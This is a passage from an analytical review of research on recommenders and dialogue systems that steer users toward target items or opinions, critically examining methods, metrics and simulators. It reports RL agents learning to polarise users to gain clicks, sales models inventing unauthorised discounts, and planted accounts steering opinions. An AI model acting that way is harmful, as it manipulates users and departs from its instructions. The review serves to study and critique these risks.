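With GPT-3.5, the interest gain on MovieLens was 5.41, compared with 2.68 for Zhu and colleagues' network. It rose to 5.60 when the prompt told the model to imagine three experts working through the problem together. On the music data, the best prompt reached 6.35, compared with 0.72 for the network. Gains of 5.60 and 6.35 mean that the probability of the target typically grew by a factor of about 270 for films and 570 for music, far more than with any trained model in the earlier sections.

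But the comparison may not be fair. Adding the target to the end of the network's paths left their interest gain unchanged, so Wang and colleagues apparently removed the target before scoring. They don't say whether they also did this for the GPT paths. If they didn't, those paths' scores could be too high, because a next-item model may rate an item highly just after receiving it as input. They also write that they trained the conventional methods on only 20 percent of the data, which may be a slip, since researchers usually train on the larger part.

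In the printed example, the user last watched *Frequency*, a thriller from 2000, and the target is Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator*. The path runs through *Paths of Glory*, *Dr. Strangelove*, *Network*, *Being There* and *To Be or Not to Be*. The first two are war films by Stanley Kubrick, and the next two satirise the media. The language model supplied these connections, since the data set contains only titles and genres. The films after *Frequency* date from 1940 to 1979, so this path is unlikely to reflect people rating a batch of recent releases, as the network's path from *Bulletproof* might. But the first step is abrupt, because *Frequency* and *Paths of Glory* share only the label "drama", which Hou and colleagues considered too broad to count as a connection.

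Three volunteers with experience in information retrieval compared 100 pairs of paths without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the GPT path to the network's in 67, 64 and 84 percent of cases. However, they were judging how the paths looked for somebody else, and nobody followed one.

### An agent that revises its plan

LLM-IPP writes the path before the user has reacted to any recommendation. In Wang and colleagues' later system, T-PRA, two copies of a language model choose each item together. One copy, the Advisor, receives the history and the scores for the last recommendation and writes short advice, such as to try more open-world games. The other, the Actor, uses this advice to name an item. If the item isn't in the catalogue, the system substitutes the one with the most similar embedding.

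A third copy, the Critic, is needed only for training. It estimates the value V of a state, meaning the total reward the system can still expect from there. The advantage of recommending item a in state s is:

A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose Eric's present state has a value of 5.0 and γ is 0.9. Recommending *Avatar* brings a reward of 1.0 and leads to a state with a value of 4.5, so its advantage is 1.0 + 4.05 − 5.0 = 0.05. Recommending *The Notebook* brings a reward of 0.2 and leads to a state with a value of 4.0, so its advantage is −1.2.

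The researchers have the Actor propose several items in the same state and keep the ones with the highest and lowest advantage as a preference pair. They do the same for the Advisor, and score each piece of advice by the average advantage of the items it led to. They then fine-tune both models with direct preference optimisation, which minimises:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [change for preferred output − change for rejected output])

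Each change is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Once the pair is formed, the loss does not depend on the size of the preferred output's advantage.

The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. The acceptance term comes from a simulator trained on old data. The progress term is the reduction in embedding distance to the target. Without discounting, these reductions add up to the starting distance for any path that ends at the target, so only the other two terms can favour one complete path over another.

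The third term, coherence, is printed as the distance between the previous item and the new one, so a positive weight would reward abrupt jumps rather than coherence. The prompt in the paper's appendix instead describes a score from 0 to 1 that is low when two items are either too different or too similar.

The paper's case study fits the appendix. The system leads someone who last played a mystery game to *Euro Truck Simulator*. The first recommendation, *Roller Coaster Rampage*, has a coherence score of 0.01, and the last step, from *Euro Truck Simulator 2* to the original, scores 0.06. If these scores were raw distances, 0.01 would mean that the mystery game and the roller-coaster game were practically identical. At every step, the final reward is about 1.67 times the sum of the three scores, so the weights seem to be positive and equal. The researchers therefore probably didn't use the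 printed formula.

In the same example, the simulated user gave *Roller Coaster Rampage* a preference score of only 0.20, but the Advisor's text called it a good starting point because the other two scores were positive. The Advisor receives all three scores as "user feedback", but those two measure the system's own progress.

The embeddings also placed *Euro Truck Simulator 2* farther from the target than *The Sims 3*. The Advisor's text correctly described the *Euro Truck* sequel as very close to the target, so the language model's general knowledge made up for the bad measurement. But the Critic learns from rewards that include such measurements.

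The table gives results for video games and books. Language models supplied the acceptance and coherence scores.

| Data and method | Interest gain | Rank gain | Acceptance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, Influential Recommender Network | 0.16 | 219 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Games, LLM-IPP with GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 341 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Games, LLM-IPP with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 318 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
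| Games, T-PRA with Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 433 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Books, Influential Recommender Network | 0.10 | 166 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Books, LLM-IPP with GPT-3.5 | 1.44 | 846 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Books, LLM-IPP with Llama-3.1-8B | 1.31 | 704 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Books, T-PRA with Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 1,277 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 38 percent over the best earlier methods. Compared with the strongest competitor on each measure, interest gain was 37 percent higher on games and 24 percent higher on books, and rank gain was 27 percent higher on games and 51 percent higher on books. These four figures average 35 percent. The results are closer to the claim when both systems run on Llama, where interest gain was 38 percent higher on games and 36 percent higher on books. Interest gain is also a logarithm, so its percentages are not percentage increases in probability.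 Relative to its starting level, the target's final probability was about 17 percent higher than with the strongest competitor on games, and 41 percent higher on books.

Much of the pull toward the target seems to come from the prompt rather than the training. On books, the untrained Actor alone had an interest gain of 1.53, more than LLM-IPP. The full system reached 1.78, though its rank gain was more than twice the Actor's. Training on any one of the three rewards gave an interest gain of only 1.26 to 1.31, and the reward for acceptance worked about as well as the reward for progress toward the target.

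The results also fluctuated. Over five rounds of training, the interest gain on books was 1.58, 1.43, 1.09, 1.37 and 1.78. If training had stopped after the third round, the agent would have done worse than LLM-IPP.

### Moving between interests

Chen and colleagues' ProRec-Video plans at a more general level. One language model writes a path between areas of interest, and another finds videos for each move. In the paper's example, the path goes from nutrition tips to healthy recipes. The plan contains a reason for the move, an instruction for finding videos that introduce the new interest, and another for finding videos that consolidate it. The videos come from a searchable database, which reduces the risk that the model will invent one.

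The system limits the size of each move by the user's receptivity, its version of impressionability. It slides a window along the user's recent history, finds the two most dissimilar videos in each window, and averages these largest distances:

receptivity = average over windows of max(1 − cosine similarity of two videos)

If the largest distances in three windows are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the receptivity is 0.4, and neighbouring interests on the path must be less than 0.4 apart. The measure is easy to compute, but it can't distinguish an open-minded user from one whose feed happened to be varied. This matters especially for KuaiRec, where nearly every user had watched nearly every video, so differences in receptivity must come largely from the order and timing of the videos.

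After a simulated user has reacted with likes, dislikes and comments, a further language model suggests changes to the interests or the videos. It can do this up to three times. The abstract reports a success rate of 85 percent, but the paper's tables contain many lower figures:

| Target or group | KuaiRec | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|
| Area of interest | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| Area of interest, no feedback | 66.3% | 69.4% |
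| Single video | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Least receptive tenth of users | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Middle 80 percent | 58.6% | 83.5% |
| Most receptive tenth | 71.4% | 100% |

The main figure reported is for the easier kind of target on the more favourable data set. The 78.3 percent satisfaction rate in the abstract comes from the same experiment, and the rate on KuaiRec was 67.0 percent. The averages across the three groups of users, weighted by group size, are about 57 and 83 percent. These match neither the results for single videos nor those for areas of interest, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

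The groups may also be very small. The averages reported for MicroLens are consistent with groups of 12, 79 and 13 simulated users, in which case 58.3 percent would be seven of the 12 users in the first group.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven for areas of interest, because the older methods still had to lead users to individual videos, and the researchers averaged their results over each category. The comparison is more direct for single videos, where ProRec-Video beat the network 46 percent to 21 percent on KuaiRec but only 72 percent to 67 percent on MicroLens. On KuaiRec, both did worse than the simple shortest-path search.

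### What the larger models cost

LLM-IPP needs one call to a language model per path. T-PRA needs two per recommendation, one for the Advisor and one for the Actor. For a path with four moves, ProRec-Video needs about ten calls before it processes any feedback: one to infer the user's interests, one to plan the path, and two per move to choose videos. An operator could avoid some of these calls by storing and reusing paths between common interests.

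Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 times as many parameters as ProRL's network without its embeddings, yet Hou and colleagues measured lower interest gains for both LLM-IPP and T-PRA than for ProRL, their own system. The language-model methods are more flexible, however. Unlike the Influential Recommender Network, T-PRA can take a refusal into account, and changing the target or adding a condition only takes a new line in the prompt.

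The choice of planning model also affects the results. GPT-4 did best in ProRec-Video, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. LLM-IPP's main results come from the much older GPT-3.5, so current models might plan considerably better paths.

### Steering while talking

A system that talks to the user can ask questions, give reasons and answer objections, as well as choose the next item. Researchers have studied steering through conversation mostly with DuRecDial, a set of conversations in which one person acted as the user and another as the system, with a target such as playing a particular song.

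*Pseudo-Siamese Network for Planning in Target-Oriented Proactive Dialogues* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that plans a conversation as a series of steps, each pairing an action with a topic, such as answering a question about the singer Leslie Cheung. One part of the network plans forward from the current topic, another plans backward from the target, and a third merges the two plans, giving more weight to the forward one. A language model then writes a reply for each step. With the planner, a Llama model with three billion parameters reached the target in 86.4 percent of the Chinese conversations and 79.8 percent of the English ones, compared with 65.1 and 61.4 percent without it.

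Planning the entire conversation in advance is risky because the user may change the subject. A related system in Li, Li and Kong (2026), *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging*, predicts only the next three or four steps and updates them as the conversation continues. It also uses the user's profile and facts about the topic to adjust the probability of each word.

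On the English conversations, this model of 0.3 billion parameters failed to reach the target 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent for a fine-tuned Llama ten times as large and 3.8 percent for Qwen-32B, which received only a prompt. Li and colleagues argue that Qwen forced the target into the conversation abruptly, citing its low word overlap with the human replies (26 percent, compared with 45 percent for their model). But this is weak evidence of abruptness, because a good reply in different words would also have a low overlap.

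For targets that never occurred in training, their model failed 23.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the same base model without the additions (22.1 percent). Qwen failed 5.3 percent. General knowledge seems to help most with such targets, which include new products.

"Reaching the target" means only that the system's last message mentions it. The test conversations are recordings, so the user's lines can't change in response to the system. A success rate of 86 percent therefore measures how often the system's last message mentioned the song, not how many users wanted it.

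Sales benchmarks address that question more directly by having a language model promote a product to a simulated customer. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,805 scenarios involving consumer goods and financial services, with customers from cooperative to hostile. Half of the score comes from a classifier that estimates the customer's intention to buy at the end, and half from a language model that rates the progress of the sale. In Chinese, the best models scored 6.74 out of 10 with GPT-4o as the customer, compared with 6.33 for human salespeople with at least a year's experience. Some models invented discounts that weren't in their instructions, which can raise the score because the simulated customer never has to pay.

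A conversational recommender can work without a target item. *Interplay* (2026) describes one trained without access to any target, so it has to find out what the user wants. The conversation ends when the recommender suggests an item that meets the user's criteria. An operator who only wants to help people discover things could use this design instead of steering them.

### When one language model judges another

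The planner and the simulated user have often been trained on much the same texts. A model that associates *Paths of Glory* and *Dr. Strangelove* with Stanley Kubrick will treat the second as a natural step from the first, but a viewer may not know who directed them or may not feel like watching another war film. Agreement between the two models can therefore reflect shared associations, whether or not people act on them.

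Wang and colleagues' first paper allows a rough check of whether a model rates its own paths more highly, because five language models rated the same paths. On films, GPT-3.5 gave the paths it had planned an acceptance score 0.33 higher than the network's. The difference was 0.28 when GPT-4 did the rating, 0.27 with Google's Gemini, 0.11 with Llama 3 and 0.06 with Llama 2. On music, GPT-3.5 rated its own basic paths above the network's, while GPT-4 and Gemini rated the network's higher. This pattern fits a model favouring its own paths, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini also rated the GPT paths clearly higher for films and Llama 3 rated them higher for music.

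Replacing the judge with a simple similarity measure doesn't solve the problem. When coherence was measured with text embeddings, a list of the most popular films and GPT-3.5's planned paths both scored 0.842.

The evaluation of ProRec-Video is more directly circular, because the same simulation supplies the feedback for revising a path and is then used to judge whether the revised path worked. A real viewer would already have watched the failed version. Separating the two roles would require revising the path with one simulator and scoring it with another.

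The choice of simulator can change which system looks best. Su and colleagues tested 15 models as sellers, first with GPT-4o as the customer and then with CustomerLM, a smaller model trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In Chinese, GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, ranked eighth with GPT-4o as the customer and first with CustomerLM. GPT-4o was easier to persuade than CustomerLM, and in a separate test it wrote as the salesperson in 17 percent of its messages, compared with 9 percent for CustomerLM.

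An overly polite simulator can also hide the harm of pushing too hard. In one follow-up conversation, a customer asked for time to think, and the seller offered a limited-time discount and warned that stock was running out. CustomerLM's replies went from polite delay to refusal, whereas GPT-4o tended to stay polite under such pressure. A steering recommender trained on GPT-4o's reactions could therefore learn that pressure does no harm.

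*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) simulates buyers who resist, but each buyer's description also includes what will win that buyer over. A loyal Apple customer, for instance, becomes more receptive after seeing that a Samsung phone has the same features. Conversations ended in a purchase 16.1 percent of the time with a limit of five turns, 44.4 percent with ten and 42.6 percent with twenty. The rate was 70.7 percent when one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, generated the dialogue. These figures measure both how well a seller finds the prepared argument and how firmly the model playing the buyer keeps to its role.

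Data from real customers avoid this problem. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports that his company's sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent on live websites. But the agent could recommend anything in a shop's catalogue, so the trial doesn't test steering toward an item chosen in advance.

Simulated acceptance is also ambiguous. Teja and colleagues' benchmark counts a purchase whenever the buyer agrees within two turns of the seller mentioning a payment link, even if the buyer only wants to end the conversation. *SimInter* (2026) uses a language model to separate "true acceptance", in which the user commits to a specific recommendation, from "resigned acceptance". If Eric agreed to watch *The Notebook* because the system kept bringing it up, the measures used in LLM-IPP and T-PRA could not distinguish this from true acceptance.

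## Steering opinions instead of item choices

When an operator steers a user toward a film, it can see whether the user watched it. If the operator instead wants the user to oppose a new tax, the system can't observe the user's opinion and has to infer it from clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, illustrate the problem with two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. A recommender that relies only on clicks treats them identically, although Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics.

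Opinions also depend heavily on other people, most of whom the operator doesn't control. People may also resist. An article that contradicts someone's views can strengthen those views. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw this effect from field research on social media.

### How far one person's opinion can move

Researchers usually represent an opinion as a number, for instance from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. Much of the work on steering opinions builds on a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, in which people adopt some of the opinions around them but stay partly attached to their own original view. For a single user of a recommender, the model becomes:

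next opinion = a × present opinion + b × recommended opinion + c × original opinion

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.8, b and c are both 0.1, the user's original opinion is 0.2, and the system keeps recommending content with an opinion of 1. After one step the opinion is 0.28, after five it is 0.47, and after ten it is 0.56. It never gets past 0.6, where the pull of the recommendations and the pull of the original opinion are equally strong:

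final opinion = (b × recommended opinion + c × original opinion) ÷ (b + c) = (0.1 + 0.02) ÷ 0.2 = 0.6

The user's opinion ends up halfway between the original opinion and the recommended one, and the weight on the present opinion affects only how long this takes. Hedonic adaptation puts the same limit on changes of taste.

An operator with a target of 1 therefore can't reach it by showing more of the same content. A target of 0.5 is reachable, but to hold the user there, the system has to keep recommending more extreme content, at 0.8. If the recommendations stop and the other two weights keep their proportions, the user moves halfway back to 0.2 in about six steps.

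These limits depend on the assumption that the original opinion never stops influencing the user. If c were zero, the same recommendations would eventually move the user's opinion to 1. Whether lasting persuasion is possible therefore depends mostly on c, which none of the studies in this section measures in real people.

For a group of users, the model replaces each user's present opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of everyone that user listens to. An operator can then influence people who never see the recommendations.

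### Agents rewarded for polarising or depolarising

The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) tested whether an operator could train a system to shift political beliefs on purpose. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). About 55 percent come from a group centred on −0.5, and the rest from a more spread-out group centred on 0.3. For each recommendation, a reinforcement learning agent chooses one of seven content categories, ranging from far left to far right. It knows which categories it recently showed and which ones the user clicked on, but not what the user believes.

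Sparr's users don't have a fixed original opinion. Instead, content can attract or repel them:

shift in belief ∝ gap × (1 − gap²)

The gap is the content's position minus the user's belief. Content draws the user closer if it is less than one unit away and pushes the user away if it is more than one unit away. The push can be much stronger than the pull, since the formula gives 0.375 for a gap of 0.5 and −1.875 for a gap of 1.5. On a scale from −1 to 1, content more than one unit away is always on the other side of the centre, so the push can only make beliefs more extreme.

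Sparr multiplies the shift in a user's belief by the user's engagement, which starts at zero and rises with every click, so the belief doesn't change before the first click. Users are most likely to click on content close to their own belief. If they ignore too many recommendations, their satisfaction falls and they may leave the platform.

Three agents learned from different rewards. The neutral agent earned a point for any click, the polarising agent only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and the depolarising agent only for clicks on the three middle categories. Sparr compared them with random recommendations and with a fixed rule that explored for 25 steps and then showed the category the user had clicked most. Each system served the same 1,000 users.

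| System | Clicks per recommendation | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Fixed rule | 61% | 20% |
| Neutral agent | 60% | 15% |
| Polarising agent | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarising agent | 51% | 23% |

Random recommendations hardly changed beliefs, partly because all the users had left by step 80. The neutral agent gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the centres of the two original groups, and reduced the number of people with extreme views. Sparr notes that this could still count as polarisation, because the average distance between users grew.

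The polarising agent moved users into two groups near −0.8 and 0.8. It showed moderate users mildly partisan content first and extreme content later, which Sparr interprets as gaining their trust. It also showed far-left content to some moderately right-wing users. According to the thesis, repulsion nudged these users to the left, but under the equation above it would push them to the right, so this is probably a mistake. Users in the centre were the hardest to move, and nearly half of them quit.

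The depolarising agent gathered users near −0.25 and 0.25, with a smaller group at zero. Clicks on moderately left-wing or right-wing content earned the full reward, so moving everyone to the centre would not have increased it.

Sparr considers the lost clicks and users a strong argument against deploying such agents. The depolarising agent had nine percentage points fewer clicks than the neutral agent and eight points more departures. But the polarising agent had only one point fewer clicks and three points more departures. The thesis reports no repeated training runs, so differences that small could be due to chance. An operator with a political motive might accept such losses.

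Sparr suggests that depolarising was harder because the agent couldn't use repulsion. That follows directly from the equation, so the result is little evidence of whether real people are easier to polarise than to depolarise.

The agents' rewards depended on clicks rather than on changes in belief. Clicks worked as a substitute because simulated users seldom click on content far from their own views. Real people also click on extreme articles out of anger or curiosity, so an agent with the polarising reward could succeed with them by finding outrageous headlines, without changing anyone's mind.

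### Polarisation as a way to get clicks

The main inspiration for Sparr's thesis was the first version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper, from 2021. In their simulation, the operator has no political aim. The system makes 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user has a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each right-wing article shown to this user raises their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75 percent. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users.

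The agent learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mainly showed articles from the opposing side, although users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side.

A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. Without polarisation, 30 left-wing articles bring 12 clicks on average from the strongly left-wing user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75 percent limit, they would bring 0.8 clicks, and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

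The agent used the same strategy on users with strong views who had not appeared in training. It did not use a polarising strategy on centrists, whose preferences couldn't change in this simulation. A simple rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then showed the most successful source earned similar rewards, so polarising users was hardly necessary. Yet the agent consistently learned to do so when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

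They call this behaviour user tampering. Under their definition, a system is exploiting its influence on users if it would make a different recommendation in at least one situation had it been trained in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

If users' views could not change, Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent would gain nothing by showing left-wing users right-wing articles, because polarisation was only a way to get more clicks. Sparr's polarising agent would still pursue clicks on extreme content, because nothing else earned a reward. By this report's definition, only Sparr's agent is a steering recommender, since Kasirzadeh and Evans chose no target. An outsider could recognise the aim of Sparr's agent from its reward formula, but the formula in the other study includes only clicks.

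Rewarding clicks doesn't always lead to polarisation, either. Sparr's neutral agent also earned points for clicks, and opposing content could polarise its users too, but it showed them no extreme content on average. This is probably because Sparr's users click on whatever is close to their belief, however moderate or extreme, so the agent gains nothing by making them more extreme. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users, by contrast, click more often once they are polarised. Applying either result to a real platform would require knowing whether people with more extreme views click more.

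### Recommenders as control systems

Control theory studies how to keep a machine or process in a desired state by measuring it and adjusting an input. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale et al., 2024) treats users' opinions as the state and the recommendation as the input. It applies the Friedkin-Johnsen model to a whole network, with a single topic and the same recommendation for everyone, as on a television channel.

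They first calculate how far an operator could move each user's opinion. The limits are the opinions the user would settle at if the system always recommended 0 or always recommended 1. For the user in the earlier example, these are 0.1 and 0.6. In a network, the limits also depend on how strongly other people influence each user.

Sprenger and colleagues' own recommenders are designed to maximise engagement, not to reach a political target. The researchers assume engagement is highest when the recommendation is close to everyone's opinion. The "model-free" version recommends the current average opinion at every step. The "model-based" version is given the exact equations, plans 50 steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again.

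In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the model-based version always did better, but usually only slightly. Both versions changed opinions by similar amounts. In the networks with the fewest connections, the average shift was about 0.5 percent and the largest was more than 90 percent. These percentages are relative to the opinion a user would have reached without the recommender, so a move from 0.04 to 0.077 counts as a shift of 92.5 percent.

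In another example, five moderate users have opinions between 0.59 and 0.83, and a radical has a fixed opinion of 0. The moderates don't listen to the radical, but the recommender has to find content that suits all six users. Their average opinion is 0.585, lower than any moderate's, so even the model-free version starts by pulling all five moderates toward the radical. The model-based version pulls them further because it predicts that the moderates will move and the radical won't. It did 57 percent better on the engagement measure than the model-free version and shifted opinions 24.9 percent more on average. The system moved people toward the radical's opinion only because that made the group easier to serve with one recommendation, not because anyone had chosen that opinion as a target.

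Both versions require every user's exact opinion, and the model-based one also requires information on how stubborn each user is and who listens to whom. Sprenger and colleagues consider that level of knowledge unrealistic and use the model-based version as a benchmark. The small difference between the two versions in most networks suggests that an operator interested only in engagement would lose little by not using the model-based one.

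### When the reward for engagement is too high

In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) let the operator balance engagement against other aims. Their system can make a different recommendation to each user on each of several topics. It minimises an objective function that falls with engagement and rises with polarisation, the strength of recommendations, differences between the recommendations to neighbouring users, and the distance between users' opinions and the ones they would hold without the recommender.

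For a single user and topic, with zero as the opinion the user would hold anyway, the cost at any moment simplifies to:

cost = q × opinion² − e × opinion × recommendation + r × recommendation²

The weight q penalises opinions far from zero, r penalises strong recommendations, and e rewards engagement. For any given opinion, the recommendation with the lowest cost is e × opinion ÷ (2r). Inserting it gives:

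lowest cost = (q − e² ÷ 4r) × opinion²

If q, r and e are all 1, the bracket is 0.75, so the operator's cost rises as the opinion moves away from zero. If e is 3 instead, the bracket is −1.25, and the cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme. The system is stable if q is greater than e² ÷ (4r), and Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for many users and topics. An operator that triples the weight on engagement must therefore increase the penalties on opinions ninefold, unless it also raises the penalty on strong recommendations.

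The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still behave well. Mariano and Frasca construct three small examples that violate it and behave badly. In two of them, the optimal policy lets opinions grow without limit. In the third, no optimal policy exists for some starting opinions, because the operator can always find a slightly better one.

Real opinions can't grow without limit, so the examples are best taken as evidence that the objective is faulty. The fault also depends on how Mariano and Frasca measure engagement. They multiply the opinion by the recommendation, so agreement between two extreme positions counts for more than agreement between two moderate ones. Sprenger and colleagues use the distance between the two, so perfect agreement counts equally anywhere on the scale. Which measure is better depends on whether people with extreme views engage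 more.

In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca assume that the operator has chosen safe weights and work out how to build the recommender. The optimal version may require the opinions of every user in the network to make a single recommendation, so they also design versions that use only some of this information.

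### Planted accounts

An outsider can also use a platform's recommender to steer opinions. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, who are not the group behind ProRec-Video, simulate a recommender that connects users with similar opinions. Each user then adopts a weighted average of the opinions of everyone they are in contact with. The outsider controls a few planted accounts, which the recommender treats like any others, and trains them by reinforcement learning. Their objective combines two costs:

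total cost = distance of users' opinions from the target + effort of the planted accounts

The main experiment used eight users from the review site Yelp, with their ratings of three businesses as their opinions. Two planted accounts had 20 steps to reach a target. The recommender connected users based on either the distance or the angle between their opinions. The average deviation from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.094 with distance and 0.110 with angle. A simpler evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined its best plans, reached 0.143 and 0.157 with less than a tenth of the iterations.

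This task was easy, partly because the users have no lasting attachment to their original opinions and can move all the way to the target. With the distance method, the recommender connected any two accounts whose opinions were less than 80 percent of the maximum possible distance apart. If all ten accounts are connected, the two planted ones have a fifth of the influence. They can bring the users' average opinion 20 percent closer to their own at every step, or 99 percent closer after 20 steps. A stricter recommender would force the planted accounts to start near the users' opinions and move gradually, much like the path a steering recommender uses.

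The measure of effort is also odd, because it depends on the square of the opinion that an account expresses. A rating of 1 therefore counts as the most effort and a rating of 0 as none. Someone running fake accounts would presumably worry more about the number of accounts and posts, and the risk of detection. The printed reward formula adds the effort instead of subtracting it, which contradicts the stated objective and may be a slip.

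### Steering through friends

An operator who controls the recommender doesn't need fake accounts, because it can choose what a user's real friends see. Pan and colleagues' method does this, but it steers the user toward an item rather than a political opinion. They justify this approach by arguing that a direct path to the item may not match how the user's interests will develop and may spoil the experience.

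A standard recommender assumes that Eric's reaction to *The Notebook* depends only on Eric, the film, and whether the system shows it to him. Pan and colleagues drop this assumption and estimate how his reaction would change if the system also showed the film to particular friends. Their model adds up two influences:

chance of acceptance = sigmoid(Eric's own interest + influence of friends who were shown the film)

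Each friend's influence on Eric depends on the friend's interest in the film and on a learned weight for how much that friend matters to him. Suppose Eric's own interest is −2, which gives him a 12 percent chance of watching. If showing the film to Jenny adds 1, his chance rises to 27 percent. If showing it to Tom adds another 0.5, his chance rises to 38 percent.

The system then searches greedily for the set of friends that best balances the gain for the target users against the expected loss for the friends. Pan and colleagues found that the method steered users effectively in partly simulated experiments based on three real data sets.

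The formula assumes that the system also shows the film to Eric, so his friends prepare him for the recommendation rather than replace it. It also counts a friend's influence as soon as the system shows that friend the film, even if Jenny, for example, never watches it or mentions it to Eric.

The hardest part is telling influence from similarity. Friends often like the same things, so a recommender tends to show them the same films, and they tend to accept those recommendations. In the logs, this looks much like one friend influencing another. Pan and colleagues assume that their information about users and items is enough to separate the two. If it isn't, the model will overestimate what the operator can achieve through friends. The most convincing test would be to show an item to the friends of some randomly chosen users and not to the friends of others.

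### Users who click less when they notice drift

Most of these models give the user no way to resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses users who watch for changes in their own opinions. It modifies the Friedkin-Johnsen model so that a recommendation directly affects a user's opinion only if the user clicks on it. Without a click, the user's next opinion depends only on their original opinion and on other people's opinions.

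A passive user clicks with the same probability at every step. A reactive user checks after each step whether their opinion has moved more than a set distance from the original. If it has, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number, and the probability never rises again. With a divisor of 1.2 and a starting probability of 90 percent, ten such reductions bring it down to about 15 percent.

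Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push a reactive user past the limit, the user's probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. A user with no social contacts then returns to their original opinion, but one with contacts doesn't return all the way, because friends who still click pass on some of the recommendations' influence.

The paper's formulas show how much this protects users. Suppose everyone starts at −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the platform always recommends 1. For users who click, the original opinion has a weight of 0.4, other people's opinions 0.1, and the recommendation 0.5, as in one of the paper's simulations. The other users click every time and settle at about 0.11. A passive user who clicks 90 percent of the time ends up at 0.02. A reactive user ends up at −0.78, so the reactive strategy prevents nearly four fifths of the passive user's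 drift. The rest comes entirely through other people and would be larger if their opinions had more weight.

The drawback is that the user eventually stops using the recommendations. If every click is equally enjoyable, the reactive strategy is better in this example only for a user who puts at least 53 percent of the weight on keeping their original opinion and the rest on enjoying the content. The platform loses that user's clicks, but it would hardly notice one such user among a hundred.

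In a simulation with 10,000 reactive users, opinions also did not return to where they started. They ended up close to where social influence alone would have taken them, so most of the remaining change did not come from the platform.

The strategy requires people to remember what they used to think and notice how much their opinions have changed. Gradual steering makes this harder, because someone who compares today's opinion with last month's, instead of with the original one, might never see a change large enough to react to. The strategy also treats every change of opinion as a loss, including one caused by a good argument.

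## Whether steering that works in simulation works on people

The opinion models in the previous section include explicit assumptions about how people react to recommendations. Nearly all the experiments with films, music, games and books depend on a similar assumption, though less visibly, because they use a simulator in place of the user. Zhu and colleagues wrote that no data were available from real users responding to such recommendations online, and they called their simulator an approximation. Whether steering that works in simulation also works on people depends on how good that approximation is. A few experiments did not use a simulator.

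### What a next-item model knows

In tests, Zhu and colleagues' simulator, BERT4Rec, ranked the user's real next item in its top 20 for 4.9 percent of Lastfm users and 26.4 percent of MovieLens users. Twenty random guesses would include that item about 0.7 percent of the time on Lastfm and 0.6 percent on MovieLens, so the model did better than chance, especially on MovieLens. The choice of model made little difference. On Lastfm, BERT4Rec succeeded for about three more of the 896 users than the next-best model did.

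A simulator could score low on this test and still predict well what people would accept, because someone might enjoy any of a hundred films tonight and the history records only the one they rated next. But a high score wouldn't prove that its predictions are good, because the test covers only the top of the list. A steering target usually starts much further down, and the test doesn't measure whether the tiny probabilities there are right.

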